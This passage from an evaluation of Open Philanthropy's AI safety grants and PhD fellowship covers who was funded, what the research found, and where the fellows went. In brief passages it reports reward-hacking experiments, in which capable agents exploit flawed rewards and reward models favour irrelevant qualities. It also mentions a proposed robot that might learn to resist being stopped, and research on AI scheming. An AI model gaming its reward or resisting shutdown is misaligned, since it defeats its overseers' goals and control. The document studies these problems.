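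The experiment used a real robot and real people, as the proposal had promised, and it dealt with an objective that left out something a person wanted. But it tested a remedy for that problem instead of having the robot spend weeks discovering loopholes. The robot also had no chance to learn to resist being stopped, which was the most novel part of the plan. Levine was not an author. The method extends earlier work by Bajcsy, Dragan and others that the 2017 proposal already listed as under review. As with Precup at McGill, the money seems to have paid for more of what a professor was already doing.

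*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), a theoretical paper on rewards that leave out some of what people care about, also credits Open Philanthropy. It concludes that when nobody can list everything that matters, designers should keep adjusting a system's incentives as its behaviour and the world change. The paper thanks Dragan and Russell, and its funding could have come from the foundation's much larger grant to Russell's center.

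Roboticists still use this line of research. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), on recovering misaligned rewards through targeted explanations, cites the 2018 paper and a later one from Dragan's group on measuring when a robot's set of possible objectives is too narrow. The underlying problem has also moved to language models, which developers often train to score well on a "reward model" that predicts human preferences. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the predicted reward for a response z to a prompt x as a mixture:

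$$r(x,z) = \alpha\, q(x,z) + (1-\alpha)\, s(x,z)$$

Here q measures whether the response is acceptable, s is some irrelevant quality that people happened to reward, and α is the share of the reward that tracks q. Training pushes the model towards responses with a high r, which it can produce by raising s. In one of the paper's examples, training lowers the share of acceptable responses even though the reward looked accurate beforehand. This shows that Levine and Dragan chose an important problem, but it doesn't show that labs use their solutions.

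### The other research grants

Pieter Abbeel and Aviv Tamar planned to work on robustness and interpretability using generative models, which learn to produce data resembling their training examples. Good Ventures lists the money as support for PhD students and summer undergraduates working on classifiers and on systems that learn by imitation or from rewards. Its entry for the grant includes no results.

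Open Philanthropy cited Florian Tramèr's strength as a student as one of its main reasons for the gift to him and Dan Boneh. It also expected excellent research on machine learning security to be very important for safety, because such research looks at how models perform in the worst case.

Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of the Stanford certificates, received his 2019 grant for his own group at Berkeley. The group's paper *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, comes closer than Bobu's to answering the first question in Levine and Dragan's proposal, which was how far a learning system will exploit a badly written objective. The researchers built nine flawed rewards across four simulated environments. Some weighted the right goals wrongly, for example by misjudging how much short commutes matter relative to smooth driving that reduces emissions. Others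 measured a goal by the wrong quantity or covered only part of the system. The researchers trained agents on each flawed reward and scored them on the true one.

In some cases, more capable agents changed their behaviour sharply and did suddenly worse on the true reward. Tests on weaker agents would have given little warning of this. Karnofsky had made a similar argument in 2016 about behaviour that appears only in sophisticated systems, and these results were an experimental example. It is not clear whether the 2019 grant paid for the work, though the topic fits the grant well.

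Steinhardt has since moved further into safety, co-founding Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems, in 2024. Dragan, who had already published on AI safety before 2017, took charge of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Open Philanthropy funded Dragan's Berkeley lab again in February 2025, with a $775,000 gift for work on AI agents that assist people (Open Philanthropy, *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab*). Levine was a less obvious recruit to safety research, and his later career moved furthest from it. He co-founded Physical Intelligence, which develops general-purpose AI for robots.

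### Ajeya Cotra's criticism

Ajeya Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy for about nine years and took over its technical safety grants in late 2023. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, she said that most decisions on these grants between 2015 and 2022 rested on rules of thumb like "This person's a cool researcher and they care about AI safety." She called this "totally reasonable" but wanted the foundation to be able to explain which critical problem a line of research addressed, why it might succeed, and what success would achieve. She said the lack of such a strategy had for years put her off joining the grantmaking.

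Her description fits the Stanford grants well. The foundation backed Liang despite disagreeing with him about research priorities, largely because it trusted his judgement and values, and it supported Tramèr partly because he was an excellent student. Nobody publicly explained how a guarantee about altered digits would lead to a guarantee about a system that could seize control of its own reward. Her description fits Levine and Dragan less well, since they did explain why they wanted to look for early signs of misbehaviour in real robots, although that explanation came from them rather than the foundation.

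Cotra also gave the case for the old approach. Forming a view on a research direction takes a lot of reading, writing and talking to people, and the money goes unspent in the meantime. The funder will probably find reasonable people on both sides and want to spread its funding anyway, so it might as well do that from the start and rely on its advisers. She said she wouldn't want a funder to rely entirely on its own views either.

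This argument was stronger in 2017 than in 2023. The foundation expected to learn from talking with Liang, and large language models were not yet the main focus of safety research, so a detailed plan written then would probably have been about the wrong kind of system. Letting professors change direction was therefore sensible, provided they kept choosing safety problems. But a funder that hasn't defined success can't easily tell when a professor's work has stopped being useful.

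As a compromise, Cotra fairly quickly judged renewals and proposals from people the foundation knew, based on their track record and concern about AI takeover, while she developed a programme she could defend in detail. That programme became a call for benchmarks of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. The call described a good benchmark, gave good and bad examples, and pressed applicants to make their tasks much harder and more realistic. It led to about $25 million in grants, more than twice what the 2017–2019 university programme had cost. A broader call for evidence of AI's effects, from surveys to randomised trials, added $2–3 million.

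She was "pretty happy" with the benchmark grants, but conceded that a sceptic could say she might have funded twice as much, across ten areas, with far less effort. She said her attempt to change the foundation's approach was "not a wild success". Some of the trouble had little to do with the idea itself. Her manager, Karnofsky, had left; the remaining leaders had less time and background to debate her plans; and she found it hard to hire and manage people for a programme that was still vague. She later joined METR, which measures how capable AI systems are becoming.

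Her experience is therefore weak evidence against choosing research more deliberately. Her method is also fairly easy to apply to benchmarks, because it is simple to explain why people would want early warning of what AI agents can do. It is far harder to explain how a new training method would keep a much more capable system under control, and the 2017 grants were meant to encourage that sort of research.

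In 2025 the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, admitted that it had been slow to act on its view that better AI systems were making technical safety research more valuable, and said it was "playing catch-up". Careful selection can slow grantmaking further, and Cotra acknowledged that her approach conflicted with making many grants quickly.

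## The PhD fellowship: who was chosen and where they went

The Open Phil AI Fellowship, which began in 2018, gave money directly to PhD students and let them choose their own research, whereas students paid through grants to professors worked largely on their supervisors' topics. The fellowship's first two classes cost about $3.6 million, nearly a third of what the foundation spent on university machine learning in these years.

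### Terms and selection

By 2020, fellows received a $40,000 stipend, $10,000 for research costs, and tuition and fees each year through the fifth year of the PhD, according to UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020). Students in any country working on any AI topic could apply. In *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2021), Bergal advertised the same yearly amounts and possible renewal after five years.

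Open Philanthropy looked for applicants with academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning, and an interest in making the long-term, large-scale effects of AI a central focus of research. It gave the fellows a "broad mandate" to work out which research would be most valuable and then do whatever they thought most likely to improve the outcome of AI progress. It also planned to bring them together once or twice a year to build a community among them.

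A professor's grant often pays a PhD student's stipend, which ties the student to that grant's subject. Fellows could change subject without finding a professor who had money for the new one, although they still needed a supervisor who agreed to the change.

| Class | Applicants | Fellows | Amount | Average per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | more than 180 | 7 | $1,245,000 | $178,000 |
| 2019 | more than 175 | 8 | $2,325,000 | $291,000 |
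| 2020 | more than 380 | 10 | $2,300,000 | $230,000 |
| 2021 | 397 | 5 | $1,300,000 | $260,000 |
| 2022 | not stated | 11 | $1,840,000 | $167,000 |

The 2021 figures come from Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class* lists the number of fellows as four and the funding as $1,000,000, but it profiles five people, so there were probably five fellows.

The averages are a poor measure of how generous each award was. Five full years at $50,000 a year would cost $250,000 before tuition, but many fellows were already partway through their degrees and needed fewer years of funding. The 2022 average also understates the full cost per fellow because, according to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class*, the Future of Life Institute paid half the cost of five of the eleven fellows. If all eleven fellowships cost the same, the full cost was about $216,000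 each.

The 2022 class seems to have been the last. The July 2025 copy of Open Philanthropy's list of these awards, *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, includes none after that year, and the foundation does not appear to have explained why it stopped. One possible reason is overlap with its 2022 partner, the Future of Life Institute, whose *PhD Fellows* describes a fellowship with the same stipend and research fund, but only for research on AI's existential risks. Open Philanthropy still funded some PhDs through its grants for people changing careers. The Future of Life Institute has since paused its fellowships and is taking no applications in the fall of 2026 while it reconsiders them.

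### What the first fifteen fellows wanted to study

Open Philanthropy published a short profile of each fellow at the time of the award. The profiles show what sort of researcher it chose to fund, but not what the fellows did later.

The table below sorts the first fifteen fellows by the main aim in their profiles. "Safety or reliability" covers work on making systems safe, robust or faithful to what people want, and on understanding what happens inside them. "More capable AI" covers work on making systems larger, more flexible or better at hard tasks. Everything else is "other research".

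| Fellow | Class | University | Interest when chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety or reliability** | | | |
| Aditi Raghunathan | 2018 | Stanford | provably reliable and fair systems |
| Felix Berkenkamp | 2018 | ETH Zurich | robots that learn safely |
| Ruth Fong | 2018 | Oxford | explaining what neural networks represent |
| Andrew Ilyas | 2019 | MIT | robust and reliable learning |
| Julius Adebayo | 2019 | MIT | provable robustness, privacy and fairness |
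| Lydia Liu | 2019 | Berkeley | reliable algorithms and their social effects |
| Pratyusha Kalluri | 2019 | Stanford | conceptual reasoning and interpretability |
| Siddharth Karamcheti | 2019 | Stanford | agents that work safely with people |
| Smitha Milli | 2019 | Berkeley | learning what people want despite their irrationality |
| **More capable AI** | | | |
| Chris Maddison | 2018 | Oxford | inference and optimisation for large, flexible models |
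| Michael Janner | 2018 | Berkeley | human-like flexible problem-solving |
| Noam Brown | 2018 | Carnegie Mellon | strategy in games with hidden information |
| Aidan Gomez | 2019 | Oxford | scaling networks towards trillions of parameters |
| **Other research** | | | |
| Jon Gauthier | 2018 | MIT | how people learn and understand language |
| Max Simchowitz | 2019 | Berkeley | learning from data that unfold over time |

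Nine of the fifteen fellows fall under safety or reliability. Maddison and Kalluri are borderline, but reclassifying either would change the count by only one.

Nine is a generous count, though, because reliability was already a respectable subject in machine learning, and a student could spend a whole PhD on it without thinking about systems that escape human control. Only Berkenkamp, Karamcheti and Milli had profiles that named safety or alignment with people's values as a research aim. Milli's was the closest to the foundation's original concern about reward misspecification. Anca Dragan was one of her supervisors.

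### Raghunathan, Brown and Gomez

Raghunathan's career is close to what the foundation hoped for. She became a professor at Carnegie Mellon, where she could train her own students. But she had already worked with Liang on certificates against attacks before the award, and his group already had funding from Open Philanthropy. The fellowship therefore probably reinforced her choice of subject more than it shaped it.

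Brown had built Libratus, the first program to beat top humans at no-limit poker. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, his prize-winning paper with his supervisor, Tuomas Sandholm, uses "safe" in the narrow sense that a program changing its strategy mid-game must not give its opponent new weaknesses to exploit. In 2019 Brown and Sandholm published a program that beat professionals at poker with several players. Brown later joined OpenAI and helped develop o1, a language model trained to reason at length before answering, which was a major advance in capabilities.

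Open Philanthropy knew what kind of research Gomez did when it selected him. He had already co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models. His profile mentioned a "humanist stance" on the risks of machine learning, but it also stated that he wanted to make networks much bigger. In 2019, the year of his award, he co-founded Cohere, which sells language models to businesses.

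Brown and Gomez would almost certainly have had distinguished careers without the fellowship, so it would be unfair to blame it for o1 or Cohere. Brown had beaten the best poker players before he became a fellow, and Gomez was already working at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. For the same reason, the foundation cannot take much credit for the successes of fellows who were already doing good safety research when it chose them.

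### The later classes

The 2020 class included two of the fellowship's best-known safety researchers. One was Dan Hendrycks, a student of Jacob Steinhardt and Dawn Song at Berkeley, who was studying how models behave in unforeseen situations and building tests of how well they matched human values. He became director of the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that published the 2023 statement on extinction risk.

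Ethan Perez, then at New York University, wanted to develop systems that could eventually answer questions people cannot. Open Philanthropy's profile of him noted that ordinary supervised learning cannot do this, even in principle, because it needs people to supply the correct answers. Training systems whose answers nobody can check is now a standard problem in alignment. Perez later did safety research at Anthropic.

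The stricter test counts only fellows whose profiles named safety or alignment as an aim. One of the 10 fellows in 2020 passes, as do 1 of the 5 in 2021 and 7 of the 11 in 2022. The test is crude and misses both Perez and Adam Gleave, a 2022 fellow who studied how to learn people's values and how to make agents robust. Some of the increase may also reflect fashion, because by 2022 "alignment" was a more accepted word to use in a student's profile. Still, the last class looks very different from the first. All five fellows whom the Future of Life Institute co-funded pass the test, so the institute's narrower criteria may account for much of the change.

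The fellows' supervisors are better evidence that a pipeline was forming. At least seven of the 41 fellows had a supervisor whose research Open Philanthropy had funded, either Liang, Dragan, Steinhardt or Stuart Russell. Two of the 2022 fellows were students of David Krueger, who had by then moved from Mila to a post at Cambridge. By 2020, Maddison, one of the first fellows, was co-supervising a Toronto student, Dami Choi, who also won a fellowship. Dewey thought a field would grow this way, with professors and students making each other's work possible. It also makes credit hard to assign, since the foundation often funded the same research group twice.

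### Whether the fellows needed the money

One objection to the fellowship is that it went to exceptionally talented people who would have done well without it, and that many of them did not work on safety. By the end of 2018, seven months after the award, most of the first class's published research had little to do with safety. That was far too soon to judge a PhD, but several fellows' profiles gave little reason to expect their research to change.

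The terms of the fellowship support the first half of the objection. In the 2021 notice, Bergal welcomed students who already had funding, if the fellowship's mission and community appealed to them. The money can't have decided whether those students did a PhD. Thirteen of the first fifteen fellows were at Berkeley, Stanford, MIT or Oxford, and several had already won prizes or worked at leading labs. Gleave was in the fifth year of his PhD when he was selected, so under the usual terms his award would have paid for very little of it.

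The fellowship's counterfactual effect must therefore have come mostly from the freedom to change subject, or from meeting other people who cared about the long-term effects of AI. Both are plausible, but the foundation does not seem to have published any account of the gatherings or named a fellow who switched to safety because of the award. Fellows were presumably more likely than other machine learning students to work on safety, but this is weak evidence that the award made a difference, since the foundation had selected them partly for their interest in AI's long-term effects.

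Catherine Olsson, who worked on Open Philanthropy's technical AI grants and was one of the two investigators for the 2020 class, disputed the assumption behind the second half of the objection. In an online discussion comparing the strength of different groups of young safety researchers, a commenter had included the fellows. Olsson replied that they were "mostly not" early-career AI safety researchers and pointed to the fellowship's description. She added that she was not giving the foundation's full case for the programme.

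The commenter answered that the justification for funding the fellows must then be "quite different", and dropped them from the comparison. The commenter also argued that safety-minded PhD students at universities ranked roughly 10th to 30th were about as strong as several other groups that funders supported. If so, the money could instead go to students who were already committed to safety but lacked a famous university's resources. Olsson doubted the commenter's reasoning about the relative strength of the groups, and neither offered data.

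Her reply describes the programme fairly, since Open Philanthropy had promised a broad mandate from the beginning and did not invent one after the fellows' research disappointed anyone. It also had a separate award for people entering the field, and described the two scholarships it gave in 2018 as part of an effort "to grow the field of technical AI safety". But the first two fellowship classes cost about 22 times as much as those scholarships. If the fellowship was not mainly for training safety researchers, then such training was a much smaller part of the foundation's direct spending on students than the totals suggest.

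The reply also leaves open what the foundation gained from a fellow who never worked on safety. It might have gained a sympathetic professor or a friend at a leading lab who would take warnings seriously. Those would be real benefits, but they serve the goal of establishing the field more than the pipeline, and they are even harder to measure. The foundation had also asked for people interested in making AI's long-term impact "a central focus of their research". A fellow who used the award to work on poker or scaling, and did not return to AI's long-term impact, met neither the foundation's own criterion nor the critics'.

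### Training outside universities

Many people now enter safety research without a PhD fellowship of this kind. The best-known route is MATS, the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors. Its applications grew about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is nearly as low as Harvard's, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. (Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder and also supports many of the organisations in the article.)

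Companies have started programmes too. OpenAI offers outside researchers a stipend, computing power and mentorship, but no access to its internal systems. It puts research ability ahead of credentials when choosing fellows. The first round runs from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*. The fellowship's priorities include safety evaluation, robustness and the oversight of AI agents.

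Such programmes avoid much of the objection to the PhD fellowship. The funder decides the subject in advance, so it knows it is paying for safety research, and a poor choice wastes months of funding instead of years. The programmes also suit people who expect transformative AI soon. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere.

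Universities have also fallen behind on equipment. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. Krueger, now a professor in Montreal, said many researchers feel they have to join a company to work on the best models, although some company employees report having little more access than academics. The fellowship's stipend could not compete with company salaries either. An average computer science PhD stipend is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. Gleave left academia and founded FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit.

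Transformer argues that the field lost outside scrutiny in exchange for this speed. A small group of funders with ties to effective altruism supports most of the nonprofits and training programmes, and many of the researchers live and work together in a few cities. Much of their work appears first on their own forums. Krueger found in 2023 that safety researchers outside academia gave three main reasons for avoiding the usual machine learning conferences: the people they wanted to reach already worked with them, they did not know how to write conference papers, and they were too busy.

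The clearest example is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the computations inside a neural network. Researchers who study language processing complained that newcomers to the field ignored mainstream work and reinvented existing methods. Hendrycks called the surge of interest in the field "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Another group of researchers compared studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, to the ape language research of 50 years ago, in which scientists read too much into the animals' behavior.

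These are mostly complaints and analogies. Nobody in the article compares the error rates of safety research done inside and outside universities, and academic peer review also has serious problems. It takes at least three months even at the fastest conferences, reviewers are unpaid, and some have ChatGPT do their reviews. But it is reasonable to worry about too many people following the same few ideas, especially when the same donors pay for the training and the jobs that follow.

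The fellowship is also the best argument for the broad mandate. Open Philanthropy picked its fellows from hundreds of applicants and included people from cognitive science, robotics and game theory, some of whom would have failed any test of commitment to safety. These fellows were well placed to notice when safety researchers were reinventing existing work or fooling themselves. But this could help only if they engaged with safety research at some point, and a fellow could take five years of support without doing so.

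The shortage of interested students that Dewey described in 2017 has since eased. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that safety is now a "super, super hot topic" and that "Academia is not hurting for students." Those students lack supervisors, so a funder repeating the experiment today would probably do better to start with young professors.
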